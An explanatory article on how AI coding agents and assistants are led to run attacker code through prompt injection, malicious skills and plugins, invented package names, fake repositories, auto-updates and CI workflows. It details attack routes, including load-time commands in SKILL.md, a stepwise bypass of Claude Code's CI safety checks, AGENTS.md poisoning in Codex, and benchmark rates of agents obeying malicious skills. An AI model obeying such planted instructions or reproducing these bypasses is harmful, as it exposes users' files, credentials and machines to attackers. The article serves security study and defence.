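# How AI agents are made to run attacker code through tool installation and automatic updates

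## How agents get and run new software

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on a user's behalf. For example, an agent can open a spreadsheet, write and run a short program to total the columns, and save the result. Agents often need to fetch software for such work, such as a code library, instructions for an unfamiliar file format, a connector to a company database, or a newer version of something already installed. Other people wrote this code and these instructions, which usually run with the user's rights over files and accounts. An attacker who can influence what the agent fetches may be able to run code on that machine.

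The model produces only text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, sends the model the user's request together with any files and standing instructions for the task. If the model's reply contains a command, the harness checks whether the command needs permission, runs it, and adds the output to the text the model receives next. This loop repeats until the task ends.

### Why a model can follow the wrong person's instructions

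In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material the model reads, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the interview, and the model may do so. This injection is indirect because the candidate never had access to the tool.

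David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 to warn against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases, and attackers used to type SQL commands into web form fields meant for names or addresses. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database can never treat the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's web page as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token. Developers can make injection harder by training a model to favour instructions from certain places or by marking untrusted text, but David C thinks these measures may never stop it altogether. He calls the model an "inherently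 confusable deputy", a deputy being a program that acts with more rights than the person who manipulates it.

This is a judgement about how current models work, and he offers no proof of it. But his advice is practical. He suggests assuming that the model will sometimes be fooled, and using ordinary code to limit what it can do when that happens. At worst, an injection lets an attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the model's tools. If the agent can run commands and install software, the attacker can use it to run their own code.

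### What agents install

A package is a bundle of code that a program called a package manager fetches by name from a public registry. For example, a developer who needs to handle dates in JavaScript can use npm, a package manager for that language, to install a date library. npm also fetches any other packages the library depends on. Some packages carry an install script, code that the package manager runs automatically during installation. A harmless script might compile part of the package for the user's processor. npm used to run these scripts without requiring approval. Version 12 runs them only for packages the project has explicitly allowed, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), which announced the release in July. If a dependency has no entry on the project's list, npm silently skips its script.

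A skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions, named SKILL.md, and often scripts or reference documents. One example in Agent Skills' *Specification* is a skill that extracts text from PDF files, fills in forms and merges documents. Its header contains a name and a short description of these functions. The agent loads only the header at startup, which takes up about 100 tokens. It loads the full instructions when a request seems to match the description, and opens the other files when the instructions call for them.

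An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common format that saves developers from writing a separate connection between every agent and every service. A server for an office calendar might offer one tool that lists meetings and another that books a room. According to Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Securing the AI Agent*, the server advertises each tool to the model with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its inputs. The model treats the description as trusted context, so whoever writes it can steer the model before anybody uses the tool.

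A plugin combines several such parts in one package. In Claude Code, the coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, a plugin can hold skills, MCP servers and hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at fixed points, such as a code formatter after every edit. Anthropic's commit-commands plugin adds commands for saving and sharing changes to code. Users mostly find plugins through a marketplace, which in Claude Code is a file that lists plugins and where to fetch each one. Anthropic's own marketplace is called claude-plugins-official. An auto-update replaces installed software with a newer version without the user choosing to update at that moment, for example to fix a bug in a formatter plugin.

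*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares today's extension formats with ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI closed in April 2024. Those plugins ran entirely on their providers' servers, could perform only a typed list of operations, and had to pass a review before publication. MCP servers, introduced in November 2024, may run locally with the user's rights, and no central body has to vet them. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted the format, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex. Community marketplaces now list hundreds of thousands of skills. The major marketplaces require no security review, and in February 2026 a single campaign compromised at least 1,184 skills in one of them.

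### One installation, from request to update

Suppose a developer wants to install commit-commands, the example plugin in Anthropic's installation guide. She types the install command with the names of the plugin and the marketplace. So far she has controlled every step, and no new software has run.

The marketplace name identifies the listing that determines where the files come from, and the marketplace's maintainer controls that listing. Claude Code accepts Anthropic's official marketplace names only for repositories under Anthropic's GitHub account, so nobody else can use one for their own marketplace. With any other marketplace, the developer has to decide whether to trust the maintainer.

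Inside a Claude Code session, the command first opens a panel that lists the skills, hooks and servers the plugin will add, but doesn't show their code. There she can choose whether the plugin applies to all her projects, to one project, or to everyone who works on a project. For a plugin from a local or custom marketplace, the panel may show only a note that the components "will be discovered at installation". A setup script can skip this review by using the ordinary terminal version of the command, which can add a new marketplace without a confirmation step and then install from it.

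Claude Code next downloads the plugin and any plugins it declares as dependencies, and writes them all to disk under the developer's account. The plugin's author controls its content, but other authors may control the dependencies. The plugin then loads immediately, after a reload, or at the next start. From then on, the names and descriptions of its skills are in the model's context on every turn. Its hooks run at their set events, and its MCP servers run alongside each session, whether or not she is using the plugin.

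Now she asks the agent to commit her changes. The model loads the plugin author's instructions for this task and proposes commands. Claude Code's permission mode determines who approves them. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs anything outside a built-in set of read-only commands. In auto mode, the default for interactive terminal sessions, a separate classifier model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it judges unsafe. In either mode, an allowed command runs with the developer's rights and can write anywhere her account can, unless she has turned on a sandbox, which confines commands to certain files and network addresses. Anthropic sums this up for plugins as "it runs as you". *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (Kapner, 2026), a guide for the software company Red Hat, describes this as full access to the terminal, local files and environment variables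 (settings that often hold passwords and keys).

Some weeks later the author publishes a new version. Auto-update is on by default for most of Anthropic's official marketplaces and off by default for third-party ones. If it is on for this marketplace, Claude Code replaces the copy on disk after a session starts and shows a notice about the update. The next session loads the new version. The author chose this version's content too, and it runs because of a decision the developer made about an earlier one.

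From the download onward, every step in this sequence uses the developer's permissions. But control over the content passes from her to the catalogue's maintainer, then to the plugin's author and the authors of its dependencies, and eventually to whoever holds the plugin author's account on the day of the update.

### Two routes to execution

An extension's code can start running in two ways, and a defence against one may be useless against the other.

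On the first route, the model reads text and decides to run something. For example, the instructions in a PDF skill may tell the agent to run an extraction script, or a setup page may tell readers to install a certain package, and the model issues the command. Because this route depends on the model's decision, the command can be stopped before it runs. The model may refuse because of its training, a classifier may block the command, or the user may decline it.

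None of these reviewers necessarily knows what the code does. Li and colleagues point out that when an agent runs a script from a skill, only the script's output enters the model's context, not its source. The model therefore relies on the skill's author to describe the script accurately. The author can also reduce how often the user is asked to approve the model's actions. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains that a skill's header can name tools that the model may use without asking permission while the skill is active.

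On the second route, the harness or the package manager runs code, such as hooks or install scripts, without a decision by the model. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* recommends hooks because the actions always happen "rather than relying on the LLM to choose to run them". An MCP server that belongs to a plugin likewise runs with the session.

Even a skill's text file can trigger code this way. Anthropic's guide to skills has a harmless example that summarises a developer's uncommitted changes. One specially marked line in the file contains a command that lists those changes. Claude Code runs the command and replaces the line with the command's output before the model sees any of the text. If an attacker had written that line, even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not help, because the code would run before the model could respond. A harness or package manager that does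 not run such code by default can help, as can inspection before installation or confinement of whatever runs.

These routes often combine. For example, a model reads a page and decides to install a package, and the package manager then runs the package's install script. *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, a list of nineteen attack methods on ramimac.me, includes skills that install packages and describes the scripts as running automatically. That is no longer true of npm, which stopped running them by default in version 12. The package's ordinary code still runs as soon as the agent starts a program that uses it.

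### The gap between review and execution

A user reviews an extension some time before its code runs. Programmers call this the gap between time of check and time of use, and it long predates agents.

Li and colleagues formally define the gap between what a user approves in a skill and what the skill can make an agent do. Let *A* be the set of all actions the agent can take on the machine, including reading and writing files, making network calls and starting programs. Let *D* be the smaller set that a skill declares in its description and header. The user approves *D*, along with whatever else she happened to read. But the skill's instructions can direct the agent to do anything in *A*, because the specification does not require a harness to restrict a skill to what it declares. The gap is *A* minus *D*, the set of actions the user never agreed to.

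The approval also covers every later session. It applies to the skill's identity, not to a particular version of its content, so it remains in force no matter who changes the content afterwards. A harness can be stricter than the specification. For example, Claude Code has isolation modes that shrink *A*, but the user has to turn them on, and they do not tie the approval to a version either.

What an agent runs can differ from what the user reviewed. The author may have published an update. Another program may have edited the files on disk, and Claude Code watches skill folders and applies changes to the instructions during the running session. The skill's instructions may also send the agent to a web page whose owner can change the text later. A record of the exact files would expose the first two kinds of change but not the third, because the skill's own files stay the same. Sometimes the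 harmful part was there from the start, in a dependency or a long script that nobody opened.

Even after a marketplace removes a skill, copies remain on the machines of people who installed it and in other repositories that added it.

### Where attackers start

The most direct position for an attacker is as a skill's author. In Li and colleagues' threat model, an attacker can publish skills under any identity, because no marketplace requires a verified one, and can alter a skill after people have installed it. The attacker can also inflate download counts where these affect ranking, or register package names on npm and on PyPI, the registry for Python. A skill author can use both routes to execution from the first day, but cannot force anyone to install a particular skill and has to wait for a user or an agent to pick it.

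An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account doesn't have to wait to build up users and a reputation, because the extension already has both. Any users who reviewed the extension reviewed the version from before the takeover. If auto-update is on, they get the altered version without having to approve it.

The owner of a linked website controls only what a page or download returns when an agent fetches it. The developer of the extension that contains the link can be honest, and the extension's files can pass inspection because the harmful content is not in them. The website's owner can also change the page long after the inspection.

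Another kind of attacker can only post text that the agent will read, such as a bug report or a comment on a web page. This attacker needs no extension, stolen password or website, so this position is by far the easiest to reach. It is also the weakest, because the post cannot run anything by itself. The model has to read the post, treat it as an instruction and issue a command to install or run something, and the harness has to allow that command.

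## How text read during a task leads an agent to install attacker code

Suppose a developer asks an agent to get an open-source project running on her laptop, which has no malicious code on it yet. The agent opens the project's repository, a folder of files on a hosting site such as GitHub, and reads the README, a text file that explains what the project does and how to set it up. The README lists one command that installs a package and another that runs a setup script. If an attacker wrote the README, either command may run the attacker's code.

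The attack works only if every step succeeds. The agent has to find the text, and the model has to treat the two commands as the next part of the job and issue them. The harness's permission check then has to allow them, and the package manager or script has to download and run the attacker's files.

Text in a GitHub issue, a public bug report or request, can start the same sequence. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue on somebody else's project. Researchers at Orca Security hid instructions in one, according to Checkmarx's *Last Week in AppSec for 26 February 2026* (2026). When a developer started a Codespace (a development machine in GitHub's cloud) from that issue, the GitHub Copilot assistant automatically loaded the issue, and the hidden text led it to take dangerous steps.

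Error messages can lead an agent to install attacker code because it normally tries to fix the errors it sees. In an experiment for Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting*, OpenAI's Deep Research wrote a small web application that crashed when it ran. To fix the crash, Deep Research recommended installing a package that did not exist. No attacker was involved, and the installation failed. If an attacker had registered a package under that name, following the recommendation would have installed the attacker's code.

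Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the full sequence in October 2024 with Claude's computer-use feature, which lets the model operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. He created a web page with instructions to download and launch a support tool. Claude downloaded the file, made it executable and ran it. The program then connected the machine to a server he controlled.

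### Why setup instructions are persuasive

In David C's CV example, the hidden line is an instruction to abandon the task. Model developers can train a model to be suspicious of such a line because it conflicts with what the user wants. Setup instructions in a README don't conflict with the user's request, because an agent asked to get a project running is expected to follow them.

The wording of an install instruction reveals little about whether it is malicious, because honest projects also ask people to download an archive, run a script or install an unfamiliar package. An agent that refused all such requests would be useless for setting up software. The agent therefore has to judge who wrote the instructions and what the downloaded code does, but much of what it can easily see, such as the project's name, description and documentation, comes from the person it is trying to judge.

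Some agents also make the final decision about whether code is safe to run. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports researchers' argument that this freedom gives attackers a new target. Attackers can try to persuade the agent that malicious code is safe, without having to convince a person.

### Fake repositories in search results

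An attacker's README has no effect until an agent opens it. To make that happen, an attacker can publish many repositories and wait for searches to find them. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026), a July report from a company that sells a business browser, describes a campaign called FakeGit with about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories from roughly 6,600 accounts. About 1,400 of the repositories were AI-themed, and over 800 of those posed as skills or MCP servers. The AI-themed wave peaked in April 2026.

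The repositories copied real projects and sometimes the profiles of real developers. One account name differed from a known developer's by a single character. A supposed connector for Databricks, a data platform, advertised 263 tools, and its download button led to a ZIP file. The file held a launcher, a renamed program for running scripts, and a long, deliberately unreadable script disguised as a text file, but no connector. When a user runs such a package, malware called SmartLoader sets itself up to keep running and installs a second program, StealC, which steals browser passwords, cookies and active login sessions.

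Island also found more than 600 listings for these repositories in public catalogues of skills and MCP servers. Some catalogues copied the attacker's full README, including the download link. An agent or user looking for a second source could therefore find the same text on a better-known site.

Island then tested whether AI products would find the repositories without being given a link. It asked Claude Code to find a free skill for writing cinematic prompts and to give installation instructions. Claude Code searched the web and opened two matching repositories, one legitimate and one from the campaign. It recommended the legitimate one but also offered the malicious one as an alternative and repeated its instructions to download a program, run it and click past any Windows security warning. In other runs, Claude Code inspected the malicious repository more closely, noticed its suspicious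 contents and refused to recommend it.

Gemini and ChatGPT did worse when asked for a free MCP server that connects to the retailer Walmart. Gemini listed a malicious repository first and linked to it. ChatGPT listed three options and recommended the same repository as the best place to start.

In all three cases, the product advised the user but installed nothing. The requests were only for instructions or a link, so the user would still have had to download and run the file. An agent that installs software itself could remove that step, but Island's tests don't show this happening. They also don't show how often an ordinary search leads to a malicious repository, because Island doesn't report how many times it ran them and its requests closely matched repositories it already knew to be malicious.

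Island counted more than 14 million downloads from about 200 repositories in the campaign's wider operation, which also included ordinary programming tools. Nobody knows how many of these came from an agent's advice, and a download doesn't mean anyone ran the file.

### Package names that models invent

FakeGit repositories have to compete with legitimate ones in search results, but an attacker avoids that competition if the model makes up a package name that nobody has registered. A model writes code by predicting likely text, so it can suggest a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. Installing that package would normally fail. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker asks the same model similar questions, notes which names it invents, and registers malicious packages under them. The next user who follows the model's advice then installs the attacker's package.

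Bar Lanyado, an early investigator of the problem, collected 2,500 programming questions and checked several models' answers for invented packages. He then published a harmless package under one of the recurring names. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems also download packages, so this figure is not the number of developers who were deceived.

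*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of package names that models invent. The researchers gave 16 models two sets of programming tasks in Python and JavaScript. One set came from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other from the descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples. The researchers took package names from the install commands in the samples and also asked each model which packages its code needed. They compared the names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm from January 2024 and counted any missing name as invented.

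Spracklen and colleagues found that commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, on average, and open-source models invented 21.7%. Together, the models produced 205,474 different names that did not exist. Whether a name recurs matters more to an attacker. The researchers took 500 prompts that had led to invented packages and ran each ten more times. The same name returned all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Many of these errors are therefore stable enough for an attacker to predict, although 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one model.

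Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, reused that study's prompts on five newer models, released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages each model mentioned did not exist. The large gap between commercial and open models had disappeared among these models, but the lowest rate was practically the same as the lowest in 2024. These rates may be slightly too low, because the newer models' training data could have included the old prompts.

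All five models invented the same 104 package names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. The registries' rules prevent outsiders from registering some of these names. More than half of the 104 differ from a real package's name by one character, which makes them hard for a reader to spot.

Churilov also checked whether anyone was registering the invented names and found that 25 of 2,282 had been taken within about six months. One of those packages had carried malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect 22 of the others, and researchers and defenders sometimes register such names to keep attackers away. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages before the tests. The models still make the error that slopsquatting relies on, but there is not much evidence so far of attackers exploiting it on a large scale.

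Sometimes the question itself contains the false package name. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with a question about an npm package that does not exist, and 16 accepted that it was real. One supplied an install command, a usage example and a security tip. The model with the lowest error rate described another nonexistent package as a Microsoft library, which gives a reader a reason not to check whether it exists.

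These studies measured what models write, but an agent can also check whether a package exists before installing it. This check can catch an invented name only until an attacker registers it. After that, the lookup finds the attacker's package and the name appears valid. *Slopsquatting*, by the security vendor TrendAI, concludes that agents such as Claude Code and Codex reduce invented dependencies but do not eliminate them, even when they check names as they work.

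### From a wrong address to running code

Models also invent addresses for real projects. Users often ask an agent to clone (copy) a project's repository and give only the project's short name, but the full GitHub address also includes the name of the account that owns the project. If the model doesn't know the owner, it may guess, and an attacker may have already registered the guessed account.

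In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) first tested six models without search or other tools. The models gave a wrong address in 92.4% of answers about ten popular projects created in 2025, compared with 0.9% for five famous projects from 2013 to 2018. The researchers attribute the difference to training data, since a model cannot have learned the owner of a project that appeared after its training ended. In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the guessed owner did not exist on GitHub, so anyone could have registered that account.

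When the coding agent Cursor CLI searched the web before cloning, 93.4% of the addresses were correct, but when it did not search, 99.1% were wrong. It skipped the search in about a third of the runs. Whether it searched depended on the model and on small changes in the wording of the request that a user has no reason to think matter. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched when told simply to clone one test project, but it searched in 80% of runs when asked to print a command for cloning it.

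The researchers then tested the whole sequence from request to execution. They registered the most common wrong address for one popular project and briefly placed a repository there. Its README told the agent to run a script that had a harmless-sounding name and imitated the theft of passwords and keys. They ran the test 20 times with each coding agent.

| Coding agent and model | Fetched the fake repository | Ran the script |
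|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

Finding the right repository and refusing to follow a malicious README were separate abilities. Copilot Chat usually avoided the fake repository, but it ran the script every time it fetched that repository. Cursor CLI fetched the fake repository in 17 trials and ran the script in only six.

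Spira and colleagues got higher rates with OpenClaw, NanoClaw and ZeroClaw, which are general assistants that can install skills on request. The researchers registered a skill under a name that the models tended to produce by mistake. Depending on the model, the assistants ran the attacker's code in four to ten out of ten trials. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three ran it in every trial.

In these tests, unlike Island's, the agent itself fetched and ran the code. The results don't measure the risk of an average request, though, because the researchers chose recent projects and the wrong names that models were most likely to produce. Each result rests on 10 or 20 trials, and several of the models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, now have successors.

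### Agents in automated build systems

Every case so far began with a user's request, but in an automated build system, a stranger can start the agent. These systems test, package and publish software in response to events in a project, such as a developer changing the code. Some projects also use them to run an agent that sorts each new issue. The agent reads text from the public on a machine that may hold the project's passwords and publishing keys, and nobody is there to approve its commands.

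Elad Meged of Novee Security, a company that builds agents for penetration testing, presented attacks on three such set-ups at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. He tested Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex on the companies' own repositories with default settings. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes a common pattern in which one part of the harness marks something as safe, and a later part relies on that mark while acting with more power than the first part was designed to account for.

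Anthropic had approved a few commands in advance and ran them through 23 safety checks. The checks treated one option of an approved command as harmless text, but the program that received it treated it as the name of another program to run. An attacker could therefore open an issue, persuade the model to use that option, and run code on the build machine. After Anthropic removed general access to commands, Meged used automatically approved read commands to get the secrets. When Anthropic blocked the route he used to send them off the machine, he sent them through a website that Claude Code could visit without asking for permission. According to Arent's notes on the talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, Anthropic patched the product three times over about three months.

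Google's set-up approved every tool call automatically. It removed the secrets from the process that ran the agent's commands, but that process could still read them from its parent process. The attack could give a stranger write access to Gemini CLI's own repository, and through it a way to reach everyone who installs the program. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and changed how Gemini CLI handles trust when it runs without a user. An attack on Cline, another coding agent, also began with an issue's title.

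OpenAI's workflow ran Codex twice in the same folder. The first run classified the issue and had few permissions, while the second had a GitHub access token. An attacker's issue could get the first run to write to AGENTS.md, a file that Codex loads as instructions, and the second run would then follow those instructions. A check between the two runs covered only the classification, which was valid, so it would have missed the change to AGENTS.md. OpenAI now runs the two stages as separate jobs with separate copies of the files, and has protected AGENTS.md from changes.

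All three attacks began with a model following a stranger's text, so better resistance to injection would have made them harder. But the fixes were in ordinary code, in line with David C's advice. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that other organisations with multi-stage workflows like OpenAI's may still be vulnerable despite these fixes. When Novee disclosed the flaws, nobody had confirmed that attackers were using them widely, according to PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)*.

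## Skills and plugins that are malicious when installed

Once a user installs a malicious skill, its description is in the model's context in every session, whereas a malicious README works only if an agent happens to open it.

The model also has more reason to follow the text of a skill, because the user installed it to give the agent instructions. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *SKILL-INJECT* that defences that separate instructions from data are therefore of little use here. The model has to tell good instructions from bad ones, which can depend on facts it doesn't have, such as which servers a company uses for backups.

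### What an attacker can put in each part

A skill's description tells the model when to use the skill, but an attacker can also use it to make a later instruction look normal. Schmotz and colleagues tested this on three models whose standing instructions forbade the attacker's action. The models carried out the action in 26.1% of runs when the attacker only added a malicious line to the body of the skill, and in 43.7% when the attacker also controlled one sentence of the description.

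An attacker can hide a harmful step among useful ones in the instruction file, SKILL.md. In one of Schmotz and colleagues' examples, a presentation skill gives ordinary advice on colours and layout, then tells the agent to back up every edited file to a "central server" that belongs to the attacker. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar skill, found in a public catalogue, that told the agent to add an attacker's address as a hidden recipient of every email without asking the user or mentioning it.

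Bundled scripts can hide harmful code from the model as well as the user. Liu and colleagues found a calculator skill whose script opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. They also found a near-exact copy of a legitimate presentation skill, with three lines added to a file of almost 500. The new lines instructed the agent to run a backup script, which uploaded the user's files. The security company Koi (2026) found a backdoor around line 180 of a working script that searched a prediction market. The backdoor opened when the user ran a search, so a reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it.

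Agents often run scripts bundled with a skill without reading them. In Schmotz and colleagues' tests, plainly harmful attacks succeeded 53.7% of the time when written in SKILL.md and 62.8% when placed in a separate script. For attacks that could pass as legitimate work, the rates were 53.8% and 71.8%.

Plugins can also carry hooks and server settings, which give an attacker access to more than one task. One skill in Liu and colleagues' collection used hooks to monitor every action the agent took and send the results to an outside server. Another redirected all requests for Claude models through the attacker's server, which exposed every prompt and document the user sent.

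### Commands that run while a skill loads

An attacker can also put malicious commands on specially marked lines in SKILL.md, which Claude Code runs before the model sees the text. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) shows the effects of this attack. Datadog sells security monitoring, including a product for coding agents.

The researchers started with Clawsights, a skill they had found on GitHub that offered to rank Claude Code users on a leaderboard. The skill's instructions told the agent to get the user's GitHub access token, which can open private repositories, and upload the token with a usage report. The researchers changed only the upload address, so that any token would go to them. When they ran the skill with Claude Opus 4.6, the model recognised the theft and refused.

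They then moved the theft into commands marked to run when the skill loads. The skill's header also asked Claude Code to approve all terminal commands in advance. When the skill started, Claude Code ran the marked commands, which fetched the token and uploaded it. The model then said it would not execute the skill, but a better model would not have prevented the theft either, because the commands ran before the model could refuse.

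The model's refusal was not reliable either. In later tests by Datadog Security Labs with Opus 4.7, Claude Code consistently ran the Clawsights skill without identifying the theft. Datadog cautions that this version may not always behave this way.

A user can have a malicious skill without knowingly installing one. Claude Code loads skills from the user's personal folder, from plugins, and from a project's own folder and its subfolders, so a developer who clones a repository and tells Claude Code to trust it accepts any skills inside. Organisations can switch off commands that run when a skill loads, for skills that come from users, projects, plugins or added folders.

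### The ClawHavoc campaign

The largest known attack through skills, which used none of these techniques, took place on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, one of the general assistants that Spira and colleagues tested. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill there, according to The Hacker News. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 more. Koi disclosed the campaign the next day and named it ClawHavoc.

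The skills posed as tools OpenClaw users might want, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers and connectors for Google Workspace. Many came with 500 to 700 lines of professional-looking documentation. A "Prerequisites" section listed a helper program that the skill supposedly needed, but this program was the malware.

On Windows, the instructions led to a password-protected ZIP file, which kept antivirus scanners from looking inside. On a Mac, they led to a web page with a command to paste into the terminal. The command displayed a harmless-looking address while it fetched a script from a different one. That script downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys developers use to log in to servers.

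The attackers made little effort to hide some of the malicious commands. OpenSourceMalware, which investigated the campaign independently, found many of them in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md. Its researchers found the first one within a few minutes.

The published accounts differ on who ran the command. Koi and Antiy mostly describe a person pasting it into a terminal, as in older scams that present a malicious command as a fix. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the agent following the instructions itself. Either is possible, because a person and an agent can read the same file. If a person runs the command, the agent's resistance to injection and its permission checks are irrelevant.

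Koi counted 28 skills that posed as auto-updaters. This disguise works well for malware because a real updater also has to download and run new code, often at set times and without supervision. According to Unit 42, malicious auto-updaters on ClawHub installed an initial program and registered a scheduled task that kept the attacker's connection alive after the user removed the skill.

ClawHub removed most of the skills and began scanning new ones, but on 17 May an account published two more with the same kind of false prerequisite, aimed at users of the charting service TradingView. Unit 42 found that these used a new server and a different password stealer.

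### Why the counts differ

Koi, Antiy and *ClawdPwned* report very different numbers of malicious skills on ClawHub. *ClawdPwned*, an audit from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports by far the fewest.

| Source | Malicious | Examined | Share | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first report | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% | Skills listed on ClawHub at the start of February |
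| Koi, 16 February | 824 | over 10,700 | about 7.7% | The same audit, continued as ClawHub grew |
| Antiy, 5 February | 1,184 | not given | not given | Packages that had ever appeared on ClawHub |
| *ClawdPwned* | 49 | 2,556 | 1.9% | Skills judged "likely malicious" |

Antiy's number is higher than Koi's first count partly because it covers ClawHub's history, including packages the marketplace had already removed, so dividing it by the 3,498 skills that remained in early February doesn't give the share that was malicious. Antiy also includes skills that Koi treats as separate from ClawHavoc, such as a weather tool that stole the agent's own passwords and keys. Twelve accounts uploaded the 1,184 packages, none of which were honest skills that someone had taken over. Two of those accounts uploaded 1,067 of them, so a large count can reflect a few people publishing the same thing under hundreds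 of names.

*ClawdPwned* instead checked each skill against a standard list of security risks for language-model applications, which includes disclosing sensitive information and giving an agent too much freedom to act. One skill it flagged collects full credit card details and makes purchases by itself. That skill is not among Koi's 341, so *ClawdPwned*'s lower count is not simply a stricter selection from Koi's.

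Timing may explain much of the remaining gap. A copy of ClawHub made just before the mass upload of 31 January would contain few of the campaign's skills, as would one made after their removal. *ClawdPwned* examined 301 fewer skills than Koi, a difference close to the number of skills in the main campaign, although this could be a coincidence.

Unit 42 also cites the security company Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the skills it analysed in OpenClaw's first weeks were malicious. These figures all describe one poorly guarded marketplace during or near an attack, so none shows how common malicious skills are in general. Koi and Bitdefender also sell protection against such attacks, and Palo Alto Networks now sells Koi's product.

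### The 157 confirmed skills

Liu and colleagues tried to count malicious skills more reliably by running suspicious ones and watching what they did. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two community catalogues, neither of them ClawHub. They searched the files for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads passwords or downloads another program. They also had GPT-5.2 check the text of each SKILL.md, because a harmful instruction in ordinary English can be worded in many ways. This left 4,287 candidates.

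The researchers ran every candidate in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network connections, file changes and system calls. They invoked each skill three to five times with different inputs, with a limit of 60 seconds. They saw suspicious behaviour in 762 skills. Two researchers independently reviewed each one and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. They classified a skill as stealing passwords only if it sent the fake ones to an outside address, not if it merely read them.

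Of the 157 skills, 115 (73.2%) had functions that a user could not have inferred from the public description. The most common was connecting to an undocumented server, and some skills acted only under certain conditions.

The researchers labelled 632 problems in these skills. Of these, 25.2% involved downloading and running outside code, 18.8% involved steering the agent's behaviour, and 17.7% involved collecting passwords or keys. The skills mostly fell into two groups. In the first, 110 skills downloaded outside code with no attempt to override the agent's rules, and these often stole passwords as well. In the second, 16 skills overrode the rules without downloading code, while another eight skills did both.

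Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of the problems in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in executable code, so a scanner that checks only code would miss most of them. These percentages are strongly influenced by one publisher, which created 85 of the 157 skills and accounts for 58.5% of the problems. Its skills each imitated a different brand but shared 26 identical lines, including assurances that the user's passwords would never leave the machine.

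The true number of malicious skills was probably higher than 157. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and their 60-second running test was too short to catch malware that waits longer. They examined 413 of the candidates that had passed the test and reported that 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired. If most of those triggers led to attacks, the total would be in the thousands, but the researchers did not establish that they did. Each of the 157 cases is well supported, and the catalogues later removed or delisted all of them, but the count is not a reliable measure of how common malicious skills are.

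### How often agents follow a malicious skill

Schmotz and colleagues measured what happens when an agent uses a malicious skill. Their benchmark, SKILL-INJECT, has 202 pairs of a malicious instruction and an ordinary task, spread across 23 skills. They tested OpenAI's models in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code and Google's in Gemini CLI, which are the companies' own coding agents.

In 76 pairs, the instruction is plainly harmful. One, under the heading of data security, tells the agent to lock the user's documents with a random password, send the password to an outside server and delete the originals. An agent should never do this, whatever its user's company allows. The table shows how often each model carried out plainly harmful instructions in a single run, and how often at least one of five varied attempts succeeded.

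| Model | Single run | At least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 50.0% |
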